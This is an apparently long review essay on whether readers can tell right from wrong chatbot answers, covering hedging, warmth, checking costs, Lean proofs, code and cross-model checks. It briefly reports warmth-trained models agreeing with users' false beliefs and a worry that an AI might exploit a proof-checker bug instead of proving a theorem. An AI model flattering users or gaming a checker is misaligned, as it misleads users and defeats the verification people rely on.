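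The choice of questions exaggerates the readers' overconfidence. The researchers spread the questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so an unusually large share were hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have judged the model fairly but still looked overconfident by 22 points. This problem affects the AUC results less, because a reader's AUC doesn't depend on their estimate of the model's overall accuracy. The mix of questions still affects AUC somewhat, and GPT-4o mini's own AUC was 0.85 on the larger set.

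All three models are now obsolete. A current model would get many more of these questions right, but greater accuracy does not by itself make the remaining errors easier for a reader to spot. That depends on whether the model's wrong answers are written differently from its right ones.

### Length, fluency and friendliness

If readers cannot see the models' confidence, they must be basing their estimates on something else, and part of it is length. Steyvers and colleagues showed the second group explanations in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", about 9 words in all. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. The extra words did not help them sort the answers: the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations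 and 0.57 with the bare statement. (Both scores are low because the researchers had assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wordings without regard to the model's real confidence, so the wording was often misleading.)

A language model can write a hundred fluent words in support of any answer, including a wrong one. Judging an answer by its length makes more sense when a person wrote it, because someone who knows nothing about a subject usually has trouble saying much about it.

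According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists at the university found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. The systems differed in both eloquence and accuracy, so the equal ratings do not prove that accuracy made no difference to users. Eloquence may have made up for the errors. But someone choosing between the two systems on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the correct one.

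A conversational style has a similar effect on health advice. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when the content was absurd. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar attribute this effect to chatty replies weakening people's usual expectation that a machine lacks human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that the reply seems tailored to the user because it responds to exactly what they asked.

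The same experiment compared four conditions: no warning or button, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional button for checking it, and a button that people had to click before going on. Nearly half of the people who could choose to check did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, but that can't explain the drop among those who had to. The result suggests that readers can become sceptical when something outside the answer gives them a reason, but that a general warning like the icon is not enough.

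*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which distinguishes friendliness from chattiness, found that a warm chatbot led people to agree with more of its incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools at hand. Some participants always used the tools and others never did, so the decision to check depended more on the person than on the answer.

Warmth may also make answers less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports research by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues on models given extra training to sound warm. These models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims, and the models were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness. A reader who finds an answer more believable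 because it is warm may therefore be misled. The research does not show that curt answers are right, because it compared versions of a model, not friendly and unfriendly answers from the same version.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot and found that those with a polite one were less susceptible to its hallucinations, so a pleasant manner does not always mislead. Politeness differs from warmth, and a considerate assistant may make it easier for a user to disagree than an affectionate one would. These experiments show that style changes how much people believe, but none found a style that marks an individual answer as wrong.

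### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

A reader who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people do this. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model was likely to make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

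In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used wrong answers the model had produced earlier. The gap widened, with people declining 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 reminded them of the payments at every question. Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as a search engine displays a summary the user didn't request.

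| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI were right on 9.2% of the questions across the three studies, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

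Only Study 2 asked people how confident they were. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5.

Under the payment rule, this confidence cost people money. In Study 3, people who had money at stake and no AI got 27% right, got 32% wrong and declined 41%, so they lost about 3 cents each over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents each. Anyone who had declined every question would have lost nothing. Under these payments, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so people who are about 74% confident are making a reasonable decision when they answer, but they were wrong to believe the AI's answer so readily.

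Having money at stake did help. In Study 3, people who could lose money asked the AI 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 for people who could not. In Study 4, where they could not avoid seeing its answer, they were right 14% of the time, against 7% for people with nothing at stake, so they must have overridden the AI more often. But they were still right only about half as often as people who had never seen its answers, so having money at stake only partly offset the harm from seeing them.

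Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, relying on it cannot have been a sensible decision to delegate. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model fails. Most chatbots they had used were probably right much more often than wrong, and a person who relies on that experience would behave as these participants did. The experiments also contain almost no correct advice, so they cannot show whether people believe right answers more than wrong ones, which is what an AUC measures. The researchers did not record whether participants looked things up elsewhere.

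The results do show that nothing in the wrong answers made participants distrust them. The answers were short replies about things like hairstyles and turtles, and participants' confidence rose to about 75% after reading them. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments on "cognitive surrender" in which Shaw and Nave secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI while it was making errors showed the same combination of lower accuracy and higher confidence.

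The exact figures would not hold for a better model. When the researchers put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they were often right, although all three models failed the question about which vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Users of current models would meet such errors less often, but the experiments give no reason to think they would be any more likely to notice them.

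### Hedges that carry information

The gap between how well models and readers separate right answers from wrong ones might come from how models write, in which case developers could fix it. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with the altered explanations, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers understood the phrases as intended, with confidence lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure", whichever model had written the explanation.

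The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's real confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations only where the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" ones only where it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" ones in between, and they discarded the other responses. In the table, the first figure is the calibration error, where lower is better, and the second is the AUC, where higher is better:

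| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in discrimination. In answers to short questions, a few words at the start that accurately conveyed this confidence helped readers more than a hundred words of explanation. This is encouraging for the proposal by Yona and colleagues that models should word their answers according to their real uncertainty, which works only if readers respond sensibly to hedges.

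The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because no participant used a system with matched wording. The researchers also picked the cut-off points, such as 65% and 75%, that gave the best results on the same data. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.649 over all possible cut-offs, still better than 0.589. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more confident or less confident, in less formulaic wording, and the results for matched wording were about as good.

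Readers who were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones did not give better answers themselves. In the multiple-choice part, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were right about as often (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2). When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change this. "I am not sure" can warn readers that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't give them the right one, and these participants had neither the knowledge nor another source to find it. The same warning would be more useful to a reader who could look things up.

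In longer conversations, the effects of hedging may be harder to predict. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty and used human-like language with 606 people. The effects were less clear-cut than they had hypothesised, and people who thought the chatbot was more intelligent tended to trust it more. A hedge is meant to warn people about one answer, but they might instead take it as a sign that the chatbot is thoughtful and trust its other answers more.

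How much a reader can infer from a hedge depends on how often the model hedges when it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and hedges on 14 of the wrong answers and 24 of the right ones. Of the 38 hedged answers, 14 (37%) are wrong, compared with 6 of the 62 unhedged answers (10%). A hedged answer is therefore nearly twice as likely to be wrong as the average answer, though most hedged answers are still right.

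Users can find out how informative a model's hedges are. The volunteer who tests a chatbot on 40 questions with known answers could note which responses hedge the specific claim, not counting standard disclaimers, and check whether the errors are mainly in those responses.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Chat products do not normally display a model's internal probabilities, but a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Steyvers and colleagues chose not to rely on this method, citing work by Xiong and others that found it less accurate than reading the probabilities directly. Xiong and others also found that models gave better-calibrated figures when prompted to consider the possible answers and judge each step of their reasoning than when simply asked for a confidence rating. For short factual answers, Tian and others found that suitable prompts could produce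 fairly well-calibrated figures.

Models' stated confidence figures are usually too high, because training inflates them. Among answers given with 95% confidence, more than one in twenty will usually be wrong. Comparing figures from the same model is safer. If it gives 97%, 96%, 95% and 60% for four facts in a summary, a reader has most reason to doubt the fourth. The comparison is less useful when the figures are close together, as they often are with a model that is confident about everything.

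A user can also adapt part of the method that Steyvers and colleagues used for trivia, by pasting the question and the proposed answer into a new conversation and asking whether the answer is true or false. The researchers could read the probability the model assigned to its reply, but a user sees only the reply. Asking several times in separate conversations gives a rough substitute, since a model that assigns similar probabilities to "true" and "false" will sometimes give each. A new conversation also avoids some of the extra confidence that models show in answers that appear to be their own.

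### Reading the reasons instead of the tone

An explanation also has content, which a reader can test without relying on how sure it sounds. One of the questions that Steyvers and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 concerned a moving cart of 1.5 kg that hits a stationary cart of 0.5 kg and sticks to it. The model had to name what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The right answer is their velocity, since they are now stuck together, and GPT-3.5 chose it. The altered explanations for this one correct answer contain several faults that a careful reader could find:

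1. *Compare the beginning with the end.* A short "not sure" version started with velocity as the answer and finished by giving linear momentum. Nobody needs physics to see that the explanation contradicts itself.
2. *Check that the reason bears on the question.* The reason in that version was that the carts may have different velocities before and after the collision. The question asks whether the carts match each other afterwards, so this would be beside the point even if it were true.
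3. *Try the reason on a familiar case.* A short "sure" version stated that collisions conserve velocity. Anyone who has pushed one shopping trolley into another knows that the moving one slows down. Collisions conserve momentum, so the joined carts, which weigh 2 kg together, move at 1.5/2, or three quarters, of the first cart's speed.

The third fault appeared in a confident explanation that reached the correct conclusion, so a bad reason is grounds for checking an answer but doesn't prove it wrong. The first two faults also show a risk in hedges that a model writes because it was told to. The researchers had told GPT-3.5 to explain why it was not sure, and it argued poorly against a correct answer.

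This kind of reading works best where the text contains everything needed to redo the work, as with the easy sums and anagrams in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. A claim such as "poetry improves memory by 27%" comes with no working to redo. An attentive reader could at most have compared it with the title of Illingworth's paper, which is about using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change. A memory experiment would be strange under that title, but the reader would have had to open the paper to learn whether it was there.

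## Deciding which answers to check, and how

If the text of an answer rarely shows whether it is wrong, users need another way to decide what to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they checked if something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. The question was open-ended, so some people probably did things they did not mention, and others may have overstated how much they check. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only when they are suspicious will not check an answer whose errors are all hard to see.

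People who did not check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would use up the time the AI was meant to save. Trust is a poor reason if the error rate is unknown. The other two reasons are sensible within limits, because checking takes time and some errors do little harm.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, $L$ the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and $K$ the cost of the check. The rule is to check when

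$$q \times d \times L > K.$$

Suppose an answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, and a check costs £4 of the user's time and finds 80% of errors. If acting on a wrong answer would lose the user £500, the check saves 0.04 × 0.8 × £500 = £16 on average, so it is worth making. If the loss would be only £50, the check saves £1.60 on average, which is less than it costs. The break-even loss is £125. This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which a check persuades the user to drop a right answer. These matter when the check is unreliable.

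A long answer is riskier than its error rate per claim suggests. If a briefing makes 20 independent claims, each 97% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%. References show the same effect. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash got 88.9% of the individual details right, such as the venue and the volume number, but only 53.6% of its references were right in every detail.

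The claims in a real briefing are rarely independent, since a model that misreads one document may get several claims wrong. Errors are then concentrated in fewer briefings, although the average stays at 0.6 per briefing. The reader does not have to check all 20 claims. If 17 are background, where an error would cost £10, checking one saves 24p on average. If the other three are prices that decide a purchase, where an error would cost £1,000, checking one saves £24 on average.

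How long a check should last follows from similar reasoning. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less productive than the one before. If an error takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. With $L$ now measured in minutes, and $R$ the minutes needed to repair an error once found, the checking time that minimises the total expected cost is

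$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{L-R}.$$

When the error rate is below $q^\dagger$, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. A worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 8 minutes if the rate is 4%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, because the worker stops when another minute of searching would save less than a minute. The better model reduces checking time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the model's error rate falls below the threshold.

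The worker also has to know the error rate, and underestimating it can waste more time than overestimating it. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who believes the figure is 1% will check for less than a minute and lose an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the time lost later to missed errors. A worker who believes that every draft is wrong will check for about 24 minutes and lose 7. These figures depend on the assumed search curve and on there being at most one error per draft. But Lijo shows that for any curve, a worker who trusts the model too much finishes sooner and lets through at least as many errors. It is therefore safer for an unsure user to assume a high error rate. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic advertising based on benchmarks may lead people to check less or stop checking altogether.

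### Proofs that a computer checks

How much work a check takes and how reliably it catches errors depend heavily on the kind of answer. Formal mathematical proofs are among the best cases on both counts. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this takes a computer.

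On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Someone who read a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the next day. They had established four things:

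1. The statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden among the 17 million lines. These checks didn't require anyone to trust Alpöge or know how reliable the AI was at number theory.

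They did have to trust the checkers, which can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel (the small program that every proof must pass) and in other checkers. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. Running several checkers helps, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and con-leche accepted the Riemann proof.

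A person still has to confirm that the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement in the code is false. Real cases are harder to spot. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

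### Code that can be run

Running a program also takes little effort, but it tests only the cases that somebody tries. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, replies to developers who lost confidence in language models after one invented a function or software library. When the program reaches such an error, it stops with an error message, and the developer can then fix the fault or give the message to the model. Willison calls this fact checking "for free" and points out that prose has no equivalent.

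The dangerous mistakes are in code that runs. Suppose a program calculates people's ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. On 5 December 2026 it gives 36 for someone born on 20 December 1990, who is still 35. No error message appears, and a developer who tests it only on birthdays that have already passed that year will get the right answer every time. Willison warns that tidy, well-commented code can falsely reassure programmers, just as confident prose does readers, and advises developers never to trust code until they have seen it work.

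Chris Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts all this for the sake of argument but thinks it shows that the developers are right to lose confidence, because a tool that is wrong about something as basic as whether a function exists will also get subtler things wrong. Krycho adds that if Willison works productively with these tools, it is because Willison has learned to expect errors everywhere.

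Krycho's inference is sound if visible and hidden errors tend to occur together. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful model invents a function in 2% of programs and leaves a hidden error in 4%, while the rates for a careless model are 20% and 30%. Before seeing any code, the developer should expect hidden errors in 17% of programs. If the model then invents a function, it is 91% likely to be careless, and the expected rate of hidden errors rises to about 28%.

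A visible error is weaker evidence of hidden ones if the two have different causes. The name of a function in an obscure library is the sort of rare, patternless fact that Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong, and a model can get it wrong while still handling dates and logic well. The developer should then lose confidence mainly in the model's answers about that library. Willison recommends established libraries partly for this reason. So Krycho is right that a visible error is evidence of hidden ones, but that doesn't mean a developer should give up the tool.

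The argument over invented functions is also partly out of date. Willison noted in 2025 that some systems already ran their own code and corrected such errors before the user saw them, and coding agents now do this routinely. This catches errors that stop the code from running, but not necessarily those that let it run and produce wrong results. A developer who judges a model by its visible errors may now see hardly any and trust it too much, so Willison's advice on testing is more important than it was.

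Some developers say that they could write code faster than they can review it. Willison's reply, that they have neglected the skill of reviewing, is less convincing. In a trial by the research organisation METR, whose data Lijo reanalyses, 16 experienced developers took about 19% longer on tasks for which they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a follow-up later that year, nine returning developers were about 18% faster with AI. Both samples are small, and neither result isolates the time spent reviewing. Still, the results suggest that skilled programmers could have had good grounds for the complaint with early-2025 tools, but may no longer have them.

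### Claims with a source

Users can often check a factual claim by opening its source, though they can't run it as they would code. An AI summary of Illingworth's paper on poetry workshops included an invented finding. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. If the user's time is worth £30 an hour, those checks cost £1 and £5. If the claim has a 4% chance of being wrong and either check has an 80% chance of finding the error, the shorter check is worthwhile when an undetected error would cost more than about £31, and the longer one when it would cost more than about £156.

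The 80% is optimistic for a reader who does not know the subject. Illingworth rejected the invented figure of 27% without checking it. Another reader would have needed to check, but could have done so easily by searching the paper for "27" and finding no such result. Illingworth now more often meets overclaims, in which the source is real but the summary goes further than it does. The summary may turn a correlation into a cause, or present a limitation as a key finding. A reader who opens the paper will find the passage, but may not know enough about research to see what the summary changed. People who know least about a subject therefore most need to check answers, but their checks are also the least likely to succeed.

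Overclaims are common enough to matter. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. For 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised, the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad generalisations.

Illingworth suggests asking the model to give the title, author, year and link for the source of every figure and factual statement, quote the exact sentence that supports it, and say whether the source found a cause or only a correlation. A non-expert then has one sentence to check for each claim, and one question to answer about it. The model can still invent the source or the sentence, so the user has to open the link, which lawyers who filed invented cases in court did not do.

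Faults in a reference are a poor guide to whether the source exists. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, missing details were the most common error for all three models, and even GPT-5, which had the highest rate of fabrication, made up only 2.2% of details. A missing volume number is therefore little reason to doubt a claim. A flawless reference is no better as a reason to believe it, because the source may not support the claim. The source may also be wrong or out of date, so for a tax rule or a passenger's rights it is worth checking the official page even if the model cites another.

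### Advice and judgement

Advice is among the hardest kinds of answer to check, because its outcome arrives late or never. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, and leaves, will never see how staying would have turned out. The user can still check the facts behind the advice. If a model recommends moving a pension, the user can look up the fees and exit penalties, and ask which of these facts would reverse the recommendation if it were wrong. The user can't look up how to weigh security against a possible gain.

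A check may fail the decision rule even when the stakes are high, because it has little chance of finding the error. Suppose that advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, that following wrong advice would lose the user £10,000, and that a £150 check has a 5% chance of finding the error if there is one. The check would save £100 on average, which is less than its price. But following the advice would still carry an expected loss of £2,000, so the user should not rely on it unless the expected gain is larger.

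Forecasts are slightly easier to check, because the outcome eventually shows whether they were right. Until then, a user can ask a second model, but it may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will probably surprise others. Even so, a user who consulted all three models would have learned little more than from consulting one.

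### What different checks catch

For many questions a user can choose between several checks, which differ in the errors they find:

| Check | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the cited source | Invented figures, quotations and references | Overclaims that take expertise to see, and errors in the source |
| Asking again in a new conversation | Guesses that change between attempts | Errors that the model repeats |
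| Asking a second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors that both models make |
| Consulting an expert | Overclaims, missing facts and badly framed questions | Whatever the expert overlooks or does not know |

Asking the model again is the easiest check, but agreement between its answers may be weak evidence that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people put hard multiple-choice science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each. The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. It was right in 52% of those cases, compared with about 48% of all cases. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was told to reason step by step. Its accuracy was 72% when its answers agreed this strongly, compared with 58% overall.

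These were difficult questions for models that are now old, and current models would get many more of them right. But the errors that remain may be ones that models repeat each time they are asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that small and medium-sized open models repeated in all 15 further attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many that did not. On the repeated errors, a method that looks for disagreement between attempts did about as well as chance. If newer models follow the same pattern, asking again will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

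A user who checks an answer in a new conversation can learn more by also asking about its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two statements, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If a model accepts both in separate conversations, it must be wrong about one, and the user can see this without knowing any arithmetic. The test misses the error when the model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because its replies are consistent.

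Checking is particularly useful for facts that change. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, so asking "Is it X?" can work where an open question fails. The researchers then trained the models on a new answer to the same question. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to verify either answer, they confirmed both. Someone who asks whether last year's tax allowance is still right may therefore get a "yes" from a model that would have given this year's figure in response to an open question. Asking about each year's figure separately could expose the contradiction, and the official page would show which figure is current.

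### Asking a second model

How much a second model helps depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. If the two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, Gorbett and colleagues show that both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and a second accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of false claims would get past both, and the second model would catch nine in ten of the first one's errors. If the second made every error that the first did, 5% would get past both, and the second would catch none. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' text answers. At that correlation, 2.1% of false claims would get past both models in the example, so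 the second would miss about 43% of the first one's errors. The real models were less accurate than those in the example, and on average 13.3% of false claims got past both models in a pair.

Two studies of how often models share errors are not directly comparable because they counted different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Tan and colleagues found that a second model shared only 9.6% of the first one's repeated errors. They counted an error as shared only if the second model also repeated it in every attempt, and they included questions that the second model got right. Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models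 got wrong, so their 60% is not the chance that a second model will miss an error.

It probably helps to check an answer with a model from another company. *HalluScore* (2026) found a 61.6% overlap between the questions on which Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet hallucinated. The overlap between GPT-5 and most other models was often below 35%, though partly because GPT-5 hallucinated less. How often models share an error also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different companies solved the same problems separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 competition mathematics problems, 3% of the graduate science questions and 14% of a broad set of knowledge questions. Agreement between the models was a better sign of a right answer than repeated attempts by one model, and a model's scores for its own answers were the least reliable sign.

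Liu's models did not see one another's work. A user can do the same by giving the second model only the original question, since it might simply accept the first model's answer. The user can instead give the second model both the answer and the sources. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed briefs of nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. The reviewer caught every error when told the true error rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. A user who delegates a check should therefore tell the model to look up every figure rather than let it decide whether to look.

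### When to pay for an expert

An expert can notice that an answer leaves out a drug interaction or addresses the wrong question, which agreement between models will not reveal. But expert review is expensive. According to Lijo, experts in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. At £60 an hour, the review costs £109. If the work has a 4% chance of containing a serious error and the expert finds 90% of such errors, the review is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than about £3,000. The 90% is a guess, because GDPval assumes that reviewers miss nothing. A narrow question, such as whether someone with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, is much cheaper to check, because a dietitian can answer it in a few minutes.

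Users can also combine checks. Suppose again that an answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, and that the costs and detection rates are as follows (they are invented):

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding an error | Average net gain if an error costs £500 | Average net gain if an error costs £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | £0.50 | 30% | £5.50 | £59.50 |
| Open the source | £4 | 80% | £12 | £156 |
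| Ask an expert | £60 | 95% | −£41 | £130 |

Opening the source is the best single check whether an error costs £5,000 or £20,000. If it finds no error, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 4% to about 0.8%. An expert would then save about £39 on average at the lower cost, which is less than the £60 fee, but about £157 at the higher cost. This assumes that the expert is as good at finding errors the source check missed as at finding any others. That may well be true of overclaims, which the user could have read in the source without recognising, but it would not be true of a second model that shares the first one's misreading.

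## Whether experience, training and warnings teach users when to trust

Choosing and wording a question, then reading and checking the answer, all concern a single answer. According to the learn-the-tool view, people who use a model for months also notice where it succeeds and fails, and apply what they have noticed to new questions.

### Generalising from a few answers

Nobody can try a model on every question, so users try a few and guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guess the *human generalisation function*. It is what a person believes about a model's chance of answering one question after seeing how it answered another. People choose what to ask partly on the strength of that belief, so a model's performance in use depends on its users as well as its ability. For a model $f$, that performance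 is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x)),$$

where $t$ is 1 if the model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of all the questions put to the model that are $x$. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix changes with the model, and that can reverse the ranking of two models.

Their example has two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user soon learns that the first model is good only for arithmetic and uses it only for that. After seeing the second solve a hard calculus problem, the same user concludes that it can do mathematics in general and gives it problems of every kind.

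Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The first model gets 10 out of 10 right. The second can answer everything the first can, but gets 20 out of 30 right. Whether its lower accuracy makes it the worse tool depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, the second model scores 15 and the first 10. If a wrong answer loses three points, the second model scores minus 10 and the first still scores 10.

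To study how people generalise from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples in an online survey. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that might. They also trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict when people would revise. It predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

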